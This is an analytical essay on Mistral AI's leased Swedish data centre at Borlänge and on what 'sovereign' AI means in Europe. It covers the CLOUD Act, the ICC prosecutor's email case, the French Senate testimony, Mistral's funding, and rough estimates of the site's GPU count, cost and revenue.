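# Mistral's Swedish data centre and the case for European AI sovereignty

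## What Mistral sells and what "sovereign" AI means

Mistral AI is a French company that builds AI models and sells them mainly to businesses and governments. Arthur Mensch, who had worked at Google DeepMind, founded it in Paris in April 2023 with two former Meta researchers, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix. They raised more than a billion euros within a year, according to *Does Mistral—the French AI underdog—have what it takes* (Rojas, 2025). The company offers a chatbot, coding tools and software for adapting models to a customer's own data. Mistral's *Putting frontier AI in everyone's hands* lists finance, manufacturing, defence, energy and the public sector as the company's main markets. In February 2026 Mistral and the Swedish operator EcoDataCenter announced a €1.2 billion data centre at Borlänge in Sweden, which Mistral promoted as "a completely European AI solution". Whether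 that description is right depends on what goes into an AI service and how much of it has to be European.

Mistral releases some of its models with open weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and which Mistral cannot later revoke. The weights are the numbers a model has learned, and anyone who has them can run the model. Mistral sells other models only under contract.

### The stack

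The industry calls the layers of an AI service the stack. The bottom layer is a site with a supply of electricity. Operators state the size of a data centre in megawatts (MW), because power limits how many chips it can run. In a policy playbook of April 2026, Mistral wrote that the most advanced models need 100 kilowatts or more per rack (a cabinet of computers). A megawatt can therefore power at most ten such racks, and cooling needs power too. Mistral proposed that public buyers accept only sites that draw less than 1.3 units of electricity for every unit that reaches the computers. At that limit, a site drawing 13 MW would have 10 MW for computers, enough for about a hundred racks. An AI company can rent space, power and cooling in a building that another firm runs and bring its own machines, an arrangement called colocation. The landlord can cut the power but would not ordinarily be able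 to read what is on the machines.

Most AI computing runs on GPUs, processors that do many simple calculations at once, and the US company Nvidia designs most of them. "Today, there is no equivalent in Europe," Lacroix, Mistral's technology chief, told a conference in June 2026, according to *Getting control where we can* (Gerut, 2026). He thought it was too early for Mistral to design its own chip, though it would probably use a good European one if somebody made it.

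GPUs do two jobs, training and inference. Training builds a model by repeatedly adjusting its weights against enormous amounts of data. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request. A finished model can run on machines other than those that trained it, so a customer who holds the weights can keep using the model after its maker goes bankrupt. A country that loses access to large numbers of GPUs keeps the models it has but struggles to train their successors.

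The layer above the chips is cloud software, which divides the machines among customers, checks who may log in and sends the bills. The models come next, followed by the applications that people use, such as a chatbot or a program that reads invoices. Mistral calls itself the only AI company in the world building the full stack in its September 2026 announcement, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. The claim is somewhat overstated, because Google also has data centres, products and open-weight models, and unlike Mistral it designs its own chips.

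### Three ways to run a model

The simplest way to use a Mistral model is through Mistral's own online service. The customer sends text over the internet, and Mistral runs the model and sends back the answer. Mistral has to handle the text in readable form to do this, so Mistral and any firm it hires to process the data could read it. Mistral, or anyone whose machines it relies on, can also switch the service off.

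Although Mistral sells sovereignty, it is not obvious where it processes data. Mistral says on an undated help page that its servers are in Sweden. But Schneider (2025), in *Mistral starts processing personal data in USA*, found that in February 2025 the company had added the United States to the places where it handled personal data on Google's cloud, which had previously included only Ireland. It had also narrowed its promise to notify customers, so it no longer had to tell them about such a change.

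According to Mistral's *Regional inference* page, customers can now pay 10 per cent more to keep inference in data centres in EU and EFTA countries by sending requests to a separate EU address. Mistral makes no commitment about location for requests sent to the standard address. Some features, including agents and stored files, do not work at the EU address, and Mistral may still handle billing, access keys and usage records elsewhere. Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) also allows for limited transfers to subcontractors outside the chosen region.

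A customer can instead run the model on the cloud of a hyperscaler, one of the very large cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Mistral's *Cloud* page lists all three, along with Snowflake, IBM and the French provider Outscale. This is convenient for a company that already keeps its files with Microsoft. It can add a Mistral model there and, according to Mistral's *Azure AI* page, pay by use without reserving any GPUs. But Microsoft then operates the service, so it could read the data or turn the service off. A customer who keeps its own encryption keys can protect stored files, but a model normally needs the text decrypted while it works.

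Finally, the customer can run the model on its own machines. The hardware in Mistral's *Deployment* guide ranges from a single gaming-class graphics card for a small model to clusters of four or more H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips, for larger ones. The guide covers only open-weight models, but Mistral also offers self-hosting of its frontier models to customers who buy support. According to Mistral's *Is le Chat Enterprise only SaaS*, a self-hosted version of its chatbot keeps all data and processing inside the customer's infrastructure. Outsiders could then read the data only if the customer let them in, and they could not switch the model off remotely.

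Mistral wrote in August 2026 that most of its customers run its models "inside their own data centers and cloud environments". This groups self-hosting with cloud hosting. A company's "cloud environment" may well be an account it rents from Amazon or Microsoft, in which case it still relies on a hyperscaler.

### Four meanings of "sovereign"

Strictly, sovereign AI is AI whose models, data and computing a user or country can control and keep running without the consent of another state or company. Few products on sale meet that standard, and people usually use the term more narrowly. They may mean that the data sits in their own country, that the operator answers only to their country's law, that the user controls the model and can keep, inspect and change it, or that the hardware comes from a supplier that no foreign government can block.

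AI services are often European in one respect but not in another. A Microsoft data centre in Sweden keeps data in Europe, but the company that controls the data is bound by US law. In August 2026 Mistral announced that its platform would also offer GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A European firm that ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines would have full control of the model, even though the model isn't European.

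Mistral's definition of sovereign AI has varied with its audience. Its September 2026 announcement listed four conditions: data that stays within the organisation, models the customer can control and customise, private and predictable compute, and systems the customer can control and audit. The list doesn't mention which laws bind the operator or where the chips come from. When it announced a partnership with the Saudi company Humain, Mistral described sovereign AI as keeping data, intelligence, compute and operations under the customer's control. A customer in Riyadh can have that control as easily as one in Paris. "It's not really about not being American," Lacroix said at the conference that Gerut covered.

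Mistral has argued for a much stricter standard to European policymakers. In its April 2026 playbook, it proposed that governments favour "European-controlled" companies when they buy technology for strategic sectors. Such a company would need to have its seat in the EU, be free of decisive outside control, and keep a substantial part of its staff and operations in the EU. Mistral would obviously gain from this, but it is right to distinguish between data residency and jurisdiction. For AI infrastructure, it asks that data both remain in the EU and fall under EU jurisdiction. The three tests of European control don't cover chips, so a company that uses only Nvidia hardware could pass. If Lacroix is right about the alternatives, a rule that excluded such a company would leave European governments with almost nobody to buy from.

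### How US investigators obtain data stored in Europe

The distinction between residency and jurisdiction mattered in practice in a drugs case. US investigators had a warrant for a Microsoft customer's data, but the company refused to hand over what it had stored on a server in Ireland. In 2016 an appeals court sided with Microsoft, holding that the Stored Communications Act, the law the warrant relied on, did not cover data held abroad. The government's appeal was before the Supreme Court in 2018 when Congress settled the question by passing the CLOUD Act.

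Section 2713 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code requires a provider of communication or computing services to disclose customer data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. A court considers whether it has jurisdiction over the company and whether the company controls the data. An American company must therefore hand over a file that it can retrieve from its data centre near Stockholm. How far "control" extends is less clear, for instance when a European subsidiary holds the data. The US legal scholars Swire and Daskal describe the case law on the term as highly fact-dependent.

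The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) explains that investigators need a warrant to obtain the content of communications. An independent judge must find probable cause that a specific crime has occurred and that the account contains evidence of it. The standard is lower for other records, and a subpoena is enough for basic subscriber details. The provider can challenge the demand, but a court may forbid it to tell the customer, for example where a warning could lead someone to destroy evidence. These rules cover criminal investigations. US intelligence agencies work under a different part of the code, as Swire and Daskal note, so these safeguards offer little reassurance to a European government worried about espionage.

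Handing the data over may break European law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts transfers of personal data to foreign authorities, though an international agreement can provide a legal basis for them. The Department of Justice accepts that, without such an agreement, a US order may conflict with foreign law. The US government can then narrow its request or ask the other country for help under a treaty. If it insists on the original request, a US court would weigh the interests of both countries. This offers some protection, but a European customer might reasonably object to leaving the decision to an American judge.

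The department's main defence is that other countries, including France, Spain and Ireland, claim the same power over companies within their reach. This is a fair reply to the charge that the CLOUD Act is uniquely American, but it does less to answer the worry about dependence. Because the largest cloud companies are American, the same rule gives the US government access to much more European data than it gives the French government to American data.

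Buying from a European company solves the problem if the company operates exclusively outside the United States, because US courts then have no jurisdiction over it, according to Swire and Daskal. Mistral does not meet that condition, since it has had an office in Palo Alto and serves customers from data centres in the United States. The Department of Justice says jurisdiction over foreign firms that do business in America is a question of fact that depends on how far they have directed their business there. However, Swire and Daskal point out that US courts cannot issue a warrant to a company outside US territory. A Mistral customer is probably much better placed than a Microsoft customer, but should not be considered immune.

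### One bank, one task

Suppose a bank in Milan wants to summarise its loan files with an open-weight Mistral model that is available in all three ways. Suppose also that US prosecutors are investigating one of the bank's borrowers and want that borrower's file, and that, separately, the US government forbids US companies to supply AI chips or cloud computing to European customers. No such ban exists, but a US order took two leading models offline in June 2026.

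If the bank runs the model on Microsoft's cloud, the prosecutors take their warrant to Microsoft, which retrieves the file from its European data centre. The bank may never hear about it. Under the export ban, Microsoft would have to stop the service, even though the bank is Italian, the model is French and the server is in Europe. The bank could run the same open weights elsewhere if it had the machines and its own copies of the files.

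If a customer used Mistral's online service at the EU address, the prosecutors would have to persuade a court that it had jurisdiction over Mistral, or find an American subcontractor that held the text. They might find very little. Mistral offers an option called zero data retention, under which it keeps no copy of eligible requests and answers after processing them, and US judges have no authority to order the interception of live traffic in Europe. Billing and account records could still exist. The export ban would shut down any part of the service that ran on an American cloud, but GPUs already installed in European data centres would keep working. Mistral could not buy more from Nvidia, so its customers would compete for a fixed and ageing stock.

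If the bank runs the model on its own machines, no outside provider has the file. The prosecutors would normally have to request it through the Italian authorities, which the Department of Justice says can take many months. That would change if the bank had a New York branch, because US courts can order a company present in the country to produce records it controls, wherever it keeps them. Many large European banks are present there. Self-hosting removes the outside provider but doesn't change the bank's own legal exposure.

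The bank could keep running the model when the export ban began, because the weights are on its own disks and Mistral cannot withdraw the licence. Over the following years, however, its GPUs would fail without replacements from Nvidia, and newer models would become too large for its existing machines.

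## 2024 to January 2026: European worry grows and Mistral starts selling compute

The law that lets US investigators reach data in Europe dates from 2018, but for several years it had little effect on what Europeans bought. Mistral itself announced a multi-year partnership with Microsoft in February 2024, less than a year after its founding. According to ITPro's *Microsoft's Mistral AI partnership has EU regulators concerned*, Mistral gained access to Microsoft's cloud, Azure, to develop and run its models, and Microsoft would offer Mistral's premium models to its own customers worldwide. They also planned joint research, including on models for "European public sector workloads". Mensch, who had spoken the year before of creating a European champion, called the deal a "major milestone".

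Regulators in Brussels were more wary. The European Commission said it had received Microsoft's agreement with Mistral and would analyse it. Microsoft had put $16 million into Mistral. A spokesperson first told Reuters that Microsoft had taken no stake, but the company later clarified that the money would convert into shares at Mistral's next fundraising. Alex Haffner, a competition lawyer, told ITPro that EU merger rules apply only when one company gains "decisive influence" over another. Mistral was valued at about €2 billion at the time, so Microsoft's money would have bought less than 1 per cent of it, and the shares alone could hardly have given Microsoft that influence. Britain's competition authority looked at the same partnership and decided in May 2024 that it did not qualify for a merger investigation.

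Merger law was poorly suited to the real concern, which was that Microsoft did not need to own shares in Mistral to have power over it. Microsoft supplied Mistral's computers, resold its models and, through its partnership with OpenAI, backed a competitor. A supplier in that position can do a lot of damage by cutting off service. Over the next two years this business risk became a political one, as European boards and cabinets began to ask what would happen if an American supplier stopped on its government's orders.

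### Where the 80 per cent figure comes from

Politicians and journalists usually cite the statistic that the EU gets over 80 per cent of its digital technology from abroad. The Decoder's *Mistral's revenue grows 20x in one year* applies it to "digital services" and adds that most of the providers are American. The European Parliament's *Report on European technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure* (2025) makes the broader claim, without citing a source, that non-EU countries supply over 80 per cent of the EU's "digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property".

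The European Commission's earlier *Report on the state of the Digital Decade 2023* (2023) contains nearly the same sentence, again without a source, but its next sentence cites a report for the Brussels think tank CERRE by Paul Timmers, a former Commission director. In that report, *Digital Industrial Policy for Europe*, Timmers (2022) wrote that European countries depend on foreign ones for over 80 per cent of the same four things. He gave no footnote either, but he referred readers to a chart from the Digital Dependence Index, which two researchers at the University of Bonn had published earlier that year. The figure very probably comes from that index.

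In *Digital Autonomy?*, Mayer and Lu (2022) used the index to score 23 countries from 0 (no reliance on foreign digital technology) to 1 (total reliance), mostly using 2019 data. Only four of the 23 are EU members today. Italy scored 0.86, France 0.84, Germany 0.82 and Estonia 0.80, for an average of 0.83.

These scores are not shares of spending. As the methodology of the *Digital Dependence Index* (2022) explains, each is the average of separate scores for hardware, software and patents:

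- Half of the hardware score comes from trade. The index divides a country's imports of digital goods by its imports and exports together. Germany imported about $104 billion of such goods in 2019 and exported about $73 billion, so it scored 0.59. The other half is the share of web page views that come from foreign brands of smartphone and tablet.
- The software score combines the same calculation for trade in digital services with the page-view shares of foreign browsers, search engines, operating systems and social networks.
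- The patent score is the share of the world's newly granted digital patents that go to applicants from other countries.

The patent score makes almost every country look dependent. South Korea, one of the world's strongest countries on this measure, still scored 0.87, because even a very inventive country accounts for only a small part of the world's patents. Some of the overall results are also odd, such as Japan and Kenya both scoring 0.80.

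A bigger problem with Parliament's use of the number is that the index treats every other country as foreign, including other EU members. If a German company buys network equipment from Finland, Germany's score goes up. The index therefore does not measure how much the EU depends on non-EU countries, and averaging four national scores does not give that figure. The index also has no separate indicator for cloud computing or AI, the services that Mistral's customers worry about.

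The dependence is real, although the number is a bad measure of it. Mayer and Lu found that the United States could rely almost entirely on its own companies for browsers, search engines and similar platforms, while nearly every other country relied on foreign ones, mostly American. A briefing for the European Parliament, *European Software and Cyber Dependencies* (2025), puts payments to foreign suppliers of cloud services and software at roughly €264 billion a year, or about 1.5 per cent of the EU's GDP. The University of Bonn (2026) reported that Europe's digital trade deficit totalled more than $350 billion between 2022 and 2024.

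Totals like these are not much use to a company deciding what to buy. According to the index's methodology, losing access to chip-design software would do far more harm than losing most of the apps in Google's store, yet the index does not weigh one against the other. A board needs to know which supplier the company could not do without, and how likely that supplier is to stop supplying it. An international court in The Hague provided an example in 2025.

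### The prosecutor's email

On 6 February 2025 President Trump signed an executive order imposing sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC). Such sanctions forbid American companies from providing services to the person named, and the court used Microsoft's email.

Three months later the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his email account. *Trump's sanctions on ICC's chief prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025) also reported that his bank accounts were frozen and that the court's American employees had been told they risked arrest if they went home. Six senior officials had left over worries about sanctions. Africanews' version of the story, *US sanctions on ICC prosecutor cripple tribunal's work* (2025), attributes the email claim to ICC staff, who said that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's address and that he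 had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

Microsoft disputes this. It said in a statement that it had been in touch with the court since February "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and that "at no point did Microsoft cease or suspend its services to the ICC." The company did not say there who had disconnected Khan. When journalists asked Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, he repeated that the company had not cut off the court but would not discuss how Khan's access had ended, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. The court also declined to comment.

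Microsoft's account has since become more specific. Hugh Milward of Microsoft appeared before the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee on 10 February 2026, according to the committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reports that Microsoft later apologised to the committee for an inaccuracy in what it had said about the ICC and asked for the record to be corrected. Microsoft still maintains that the court decided who could use the service.

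If Microsoft is right, Khan lost his email account but the rest of the court kept theirs, and the popular story that an American company switched off an international court is false. This is only modest comfort for a European customer, because Khan still lost his account as a result of an American order, whether Microsoft removed him or the court did so after talking to Microsoft. A customer that removes its own employee because it thinks its supplier will otherwise have to act is not really in control of its email.

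Microsoft seems to have recognised the problem. According to a report in the German magazine WirtschaftsWoche, cited by heise online, the company's lawyers had found a way to comply with sanctions without closing accounts. They concluded that Microsoft only provides a technical platform and that customers must decide which employees may use it, so Microsoft would stay out of any similar case. This would help if it held up, but it is a US company's interpretation of US law, and the US government might disagree.

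Buying European would not have solved everything either. The bank accounts that Khan lost were in Britain. Organisations that worked with the court also cut back on that work because they feared becoming targets. A European company that does business in America may obey American sanctions to protect that business. Mistral does business there too, so it could face the same choice.

### Microsoft before the French Senate

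On 10 June 2025, less than a month after the AP story, a French Senate committee investigating state spending questioned two Microsoft France executives in Paris. The hearing concerned who can read the data, an older worry than the one in the ICC affair, which was about keeping a service running. The French Senate's *Convocation* (2025) lists the executives as Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs, and Pierre Lagarde, technical director for the public sector.

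The senators were interested in data that Microsoft handled under contracts with UGAP, which buys for French schools, town halls and other public institutions, according to heise online's *Not sovereign*. They asked Carniaux whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the US authorities without France's explicit agreement. He said he could not, according to All About Industries' *Microsoft confirms US access to EU data even with local hosting*, but added that it had never happened. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* says both men tried to reassure the senators about Microsoft's safeguards, but quotes the company's position as "If we are compelled, we provide the data".

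Lawyers already knew this, because any American cloud company would have had to give the same answer since the CLOUD Act passed. Carniaux deserves some credit for giving it plainly. But a French legislator could now quote Microsoft's own legal director instead of a law professor, and it became harder to sell a data centre in France as a complete answer to the problem. Parliament's 2025 briefing makes the same objection to the "sovereign" clouds that hyperscalers offer in Europe, saying they only partly reduce the risk because ownership and legal control stay outside the EU.

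The French Senate inquiry concluded that the state had not done enough to protect public data from the digital giants. Acting on that conclusion has been harder. A Senate committee later considered a bill to restrict the use of foreign cloud providers. According to the Senate's report on the bill, the committee agreed that these providers were a risk to sovereignty but narrowed the bill, partly because some local authorities would have struggled with the cost and the technical work.

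### Berlin and Greenland

On 18 November 2025 President Emmanuel Macron and Chancellor Friedrich Merz attended a Franco-German summit on European digital sovereignty in Berlin. Companies announced more than €12 billion of investment at the summit, mainly private money, some of which they would probably have spent anyway. The summit mattered more as a sign that Germany now wanted to be seen as agreeing with France, after its government had long been more relaxed about American technology.

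In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his demand for Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark. He withdrew the threat within days. The dispute did not involve cloud companies and nobody lost access to any services, but governments that had just seen the US use trade to press an ally for territory might reasonably wonder whether it would use technology next. Digital Watch's *Europe rethinks dependence on US Big Tech* attributes renewed worries about cloud services and AI to transatlantic tension. Soon after the dispute, according to The Decoder, Mensch told the Financial Times that Europe had realized its dependence on US digital services was excessive and had reached a breaking point. Mensch has a commercial interest in this argument, since Mistral sells an alternative to US providers.

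The European Parliament adopted its report on technological sovereignty on 22 January, the day after Trump backed down over Greenland. The vote was 471 to 68, with support from the centre-right, the social democrats, the liberals and the Greens, according to Briefly's *Europe votes to tackle deep dependence on US tech in sovereignty drive*. The industry committee had finished the text in June 2025, so it was not drafted in response to the January dispute. It asks the Commission to list Europe's critical digital dependencies and suggests that public buyers could favour European products in those areas. The resolution is not binding, but the Commission could see from the size of the majority that a law on the subject would probably find votes.

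### What companies and the public made of it

Large companies had begun to talk about digital dependence as a risk to be managed. In InCyber's *Facing digital dependence*, Bernard Gavgani, an adviser to the management of the French bank BNP Paribas, called it a systemic risk. Emmanuel Garnier, who runs cybersecurity at the nuclear fuel company Orano, warned that a single fault can spread to everyone who shares the same infrastructure. He had in mind the 2025 failures at Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds.

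Garnier's worry about outages is different from the worry about Washington. Outages are accidents that can also happen to a European cloud, so a company that fears them needs a second supplier, which could be American. Protection against an order from the US government requires a supplier outside American reach, which might well be smaller and less reliable. Sellers of sovereign technology have an interest in treating the two worries as one.

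Europeans were divided on whether American services could realistically be replaced. YouGov asked people in five countries how realistic it would be for European governments and businesses to switch to European services. Digital Politics' *Digital sovereignty* reports that 41 per cent thought it unrealistic, 40 per cent thought it realistic and 19 per cent did not know. Germans were the most doubtful of the nationalities it singles out, with 51 per cent calling a switch unrealistic, compared with 32 per cent in both France and Poland. Few respondents will ever have had to choose a cloud provider, so their answers are better evidence of how much political patience there would be for a costly switch than of whether one would work.

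### Why Mistral wanted its own data centres

On 11 June 2025, the day after Carniaux's testimony, Mistral announced that it would start selling computing power as well as models. The service, Mistral Compute, would let customers rent GPUs in a Mistral-run data centre in France, either as bare machines or with Mistral's software. Mistral planned to begin with 18,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, then among the most advanced on the market.

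This was an unusual step for a young AI company. Chips and buildings are expensive and lose value quickly, and Microsoft was willing to rent Mistral as much capacity as it could pay for. The most obvious reason for the step was that Mistral told customers to worry about American suppliers, and it would be in an awkward position if it depended on one itself. Mensch later wrote, in the Mistral playbook of April 2026, that controlling AI and its infrastructure was "not optional".

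There was also a financial argument. A company that serves customers by day has idle chips at night. Mistral uses those hours to train new models on the same machines, according to The Decoder. Training suits the quiet hours because nobody is waiting for the answer. Suppose a chip costs €30,000 and lasts five years. The purchase price comes to about 70 cents per hour of use if the chip runs around the clock, but about €1.40 if it is idle half the time. A company that rents can also avoid paying for idle chips by handing them back, but it then pays the owner's profit on every hour it uses, and it may not get the chips back when it needs them.

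Owning the machines also meant Mistral could make money by selling compute, even when an American model was clearly better than its own. A bank or ministry that wants to train its own system, or run someone else's open weights, still needs GPUs, and it has fewer suppliers to choose from if it wants an operator based in Europe.

This works only if the machines stay busy, because an owner has to keep paying for the chips even if customers leave, while a tenant can stop renting. Mistral was also reducing its dependence on Microsoft by buying more from Nvidia. That was arguably a good trade, since installed chips keep working, but an American company could still decide how fast Mistral grew.

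### The ASML round

To sell compute, Mistral needed far more money than a company that only makes models. European start-ups struggle to raise large sums at home. Mistral's playbook puts Europe's share of global venture capital funds at 5 per cent, against 52 per cent for the United States. In September 2025 ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, led a €1.7 billion funding round that valued Mistral at €11.7 billion. ASML contributed €1.3 billion, which bought it about 11 per cent of the company, and received a seat on Mistral's strategic committee.

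Sander Tordoir, chief economist at the Centre for European Reform, called ASML's investment "a bet on the future of a sovereign tech ecosystem" in the centre's *Mistral emerges as last, best hope for European AI contender* (2025). The investment made ASML, a large European industrial company, Mistral's leading investor, ahead of the American venture funds that had backed Mistral earlier. ASML also had commercial reasons to invest, since it planned to use Mistral's models in its own products and research.

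Europe lacks most of the supply chain between ASML and Mistral. ASML sells its machines to chip manufacturers, chiefly in Asia and the United States. The most advanced of them, TSMC in Taiwan, makes the GPUs that Nvidia designs and Mistral buys. ASML could therefore help Mistral pay for chips but not supply them. Mistral's main supplier, Nvidia, also took part in the round, having first invested in the company in 2024.

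The round gave Mistral enough money to start building, but not enough to leave American cloud providers immediately. When Mistral announced the Swedish data centre in February 2026, some of its services still ran on hyperscalers' servers, according to The Decoder.

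## 11 February 2026: what was agreed at Borlänge

Five months after the ASML round, Mistral announced its first AI infrastructure outside France. In the press release that EcoDataCenter (2026) published on 11 February, the two companies described a "strategic, long-term investment of €1.2 billion" in Sweden. EcoDataCenter will design, build and run a data centre on its site at Borlänge, a town northwest of Stockholm, and Mistral will fill it with computers that use Vera Rubin, Nvidia's latest generation of GPUs. The companies plan to open the data centre in 2027, and Mistral intends to use it to develop and run its next models.

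Tech.eu's *Mistral boss calls for European unity in AI race* reports that Mensch gave the data centre's size on the day of the announcement, on stage at Techarena, a technology conference in Stockholm. He said the site would have 23 MW, "which is quite significant and can actually serve a lot of enterprises". The press release leaves out this figure, how long the agreement lasts, how the companies divide the cost and what the €1.2 billion pays for. The last omission matters because the sum is about 70 per cent of what Mistral raised in the ASML round.

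### Mistral is a tenant

News reports differed on whether Mistral would build data centres or lease capacity. AFP reported that the company would build them itself, in a story FOX41 Yakima ran as *French AI firm Mistral to build data centres in Sweden*. BeBeez gave its trade report a similar headline, *French AI firm Mistral signs $1.2bn deal to build EcoDataCenter facility* (2026), but wrote in the first sentence that Mistral would lease capacity.

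Mistral is leasing its capacity at Borlänge. Baxtel's *EcoDataCenter*, a profile in a directory of data centres, lists EcoDataCenter as the owner of the buildings and Mistral as the tenant of 23 of the 24 MW in the first two buildings. Under this colocation arrangement, Mistral does not have to learn how to build a data centre, but it depends on EcoDataCenter to finish on time and keep the electricity on.

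Mistral will occupy nearly all of two buildings but only a small part of the campus. EcoDataCenter expects to have access to 250 MW when the site opens, so Mistral's share is about 9 per cent. Baxtel reports that the campus could grow to 600 MW and as many as nine buildings over eight to ten years.

The landlord, EcoDataCenter, is Swedish. A local energy company and a data centre operator set it up as a joint venture in the mid-2010s, and the Nordic property investor Areim took a majority stake in 2018 for around SEK 200 million, according to BeBeez. The Nordic Investment Bank lent the company SEK 280 million for its older site at Falun, and the bank's *EcoDC AB* (2024) names Areim as the owner. In April 2025 EcoDataCenter sold three smaller Swedish facilities to concentrate on very large ones.

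EcoDataCenter's other customers include BMW, the German translation company DeepL and CoreWeave, an American company that rents out GPUs. So EcoDataCenter rents space to whoever needs a lot of power, rather than specialising in sovereign computing. CoreWeave's machines at Falun are about 14 kilometres from where Mistral's will be.

### How many GPUs fit in 23 MW

Neither company has said how many GPUs Borlänge will have, but Mistral's first data centre, near Paris, allows a rough estimate. According to the Financial Times' *Mistral raises $830mn to build Nvidia-powered AI centres in Europe*, that site will hold 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. It has 44 MW of power, or about 314 chips per megawatt. At the same ratio, Borlänge's 23 MW would be enough for about 7,200.

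The true number could be quite different, partly because the two power figures may not measure the same thing. Baxtel counts Borlänge's 24 MW as capacity for computers alone, whereas the 44 MW near Paris may include cooling. Mistral has proposed a limit for public buyers of 1.3 units of electricity for every unit that reaches the computers. If the Paris site ran at that limit, its computers would have about 34 MW. The ratio would then rise to about 408 chips per megawatt, and Borlänge could hold 9,400.

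The other reason is that Borlänge will use newer chips. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have tended to draw more power with each generation. If a Vera Rubin chip and its share of the surrounding equipment needed 50% more power than a GB300, the estimate of 7,200 would fall to 4,800. Each new chip also does considerably more work, so the site would be no less useful, and GPU counts are a poor way to compare sites that use different generations.

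Mensch's remark that 23 MW can serve many companies seems fair. Some of Mistral's larger open models need at least four H100s, an older Nvidia chip. Even if the new chips were no better than H100s, 7,200 of them could run 1,800 copies of such a model, and each copy can answer many people at once. The site is much less impressive for training models, since the leading American companies use clusters many times larger.

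### What the €1.2 billion pays for

€1.2 billion for 23 MW is about €52 million per megawatt, which is far too much for buildings alone. The construction company ByggPartner (2025) estimated the value of its contract for one new EcoDataCenter hall at Falun at SEK 650 million, or about €61 million. At Borlänge, the installation company Bravida is fitting power supply and lighting in two halls for about SEK 100 million each. If each Borlänge hall costs as much to build as the one at Falun, the two would cost around €140 million with Bravida's work added. Cooling and backup generators may cost extra, but even if they doubled the total, it would be less than a quarter of €1.2 billion.

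Most of the money must therefore go on something else, and the obvious candidate is chips. A rough budget for 23 MW over five years might look like this:

- **GPUs:** €360 million to €730 million. Mistral borrowed $830 million for the site near Paris, or about €50,000 for each GPU there. The lower figure applies that price to 7,200 chips, and the higher one assumes that Vera Rubin chips cost twice as much.
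- **Buildings:** €140 million to €280 million. EcoDataCenter pays this first and recovers it through the rent.
- **Electricity:** about €50 million. Computers drawing 23 MW around the clock use roughly 200 million kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost €10 million at an assumed price of 5 cents each.

The total is between €550 million and €1.06 billion, before interest, staff and the landlord's profit. This estimate is crude, partly because the loan may not have covered the full price of the Paris machines and may have paid for things other than chips. Even so, it makes €1.2 billion a believable price for 23 MW if that includes both the chips and several years' rent.

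The money might also cover later phases. Tech.eu describes the 23 MW data centre as "part of" a €1.2 billion investment, but the Financial Times describes a €1.2 billion facility that provides 23 MW. The second reading is more likely, because the 23 MW facility alone can account for the sum and Mistral has not announced any further buildings at Borlänge. In either case, the Swedish economy will not receive the full €1.2 billion. If chips take up half of it, much of that half will go to Nvidia.

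### The forecast of €2 billion in revenue

Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, expects the site to earn back much more than it costs. The joint press release contains no revenue forecast, but the Financial Times reported in March 2026 that he had said the data centre would generate more than €2 billion over the next five years. He was raising money when he made that forecast.

€2 billion over five years averages €400 million a year. The Decoder put Mistral's annualised revenue at just over $400 million in February 2026, so this one site would have to bring in more than the whole company did when Mensch announced it. The target is harder still if he was counting the five years from March 2026, because the site will not open until 2027 and would have about four years to earn the money.

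€400 million a year from 7,200 GPUs running around the clock is about €6.30 per GPU-hour. If the €1.2 billion is the full cost over the same five years, each GPU-hour costs Mistral about €3.80. The margin is healthy but disappears if paying customers use the chips only 60 per cent of the time.

Mistral also wants to train its own models on the GPUs at night. When requests drop off in the evening, it can shut down some of the running copies of its models and give their GPUs to a training job. The job loads the state it saved that morning, runs through the night and saves its progress again before customers return. This suits Mistral because its customers are mostly in Europe, so their nights largely coincide.

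If training takes eight hours in every 24, the other 16 would have to bring in about €9.50 per GPU to reach €400 million a year. That may be possible when Mistral sells answers from its own models, for which it can charge more than for bare computing power. Training at night also gives Mistral better models to sell later, though this does not count as revenue.

The arrangement has limits. A customer who rents GPUs outright will expect to have them at night too, so the more computing power Mistral sells this way, the less it has left for training. Large training runs also use thousands of chips together for weeks, and stopping every morning would slow them down a lot. The night hours suit smaller jobs better, such as adapting an existing model to a customer's documents.

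A large tenant could make the forecast much easier to meet. Baxtel reports that Microsoft agreed in July 2026 to rent capacity from Mistral in France and Sweden. But *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*, a Reuters report by Dastin based partly on an interview with Mensch, mentions only data centres in France. The Reuters report is the better evidence, so it is doubtful that Microsoft will rent capacity at Borlänge.

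### Why Mistral chose Sweden

Mensch said on stage that Mistral chose Sweden because it has low-carbon energy and Mistral's European customers care about sustainability. The electricity at EcoDataCenter's Falun site is 75 per cent hydropower and 25 per cent wind, according to EcoDataCenter's *Data Center*, and the company promises renewable energy at Borlänge too. This is a good reason to prefer Sweden to Poland or Germany, but not to France, where nuclear reactors produce most of the electricity and emit very little carbon.

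Mensch has also said that Swedish energy is relatively cheap, according to The Decoder, but the saving is small next to the other costs. In the budget above, electricity costs €10 million a year. If it cost twice as much elsewhere, Mistral would spend an extra €50 million over five years, which is about 4 per cent of €1.2 billion and less than a modest discount on GPUs would save.

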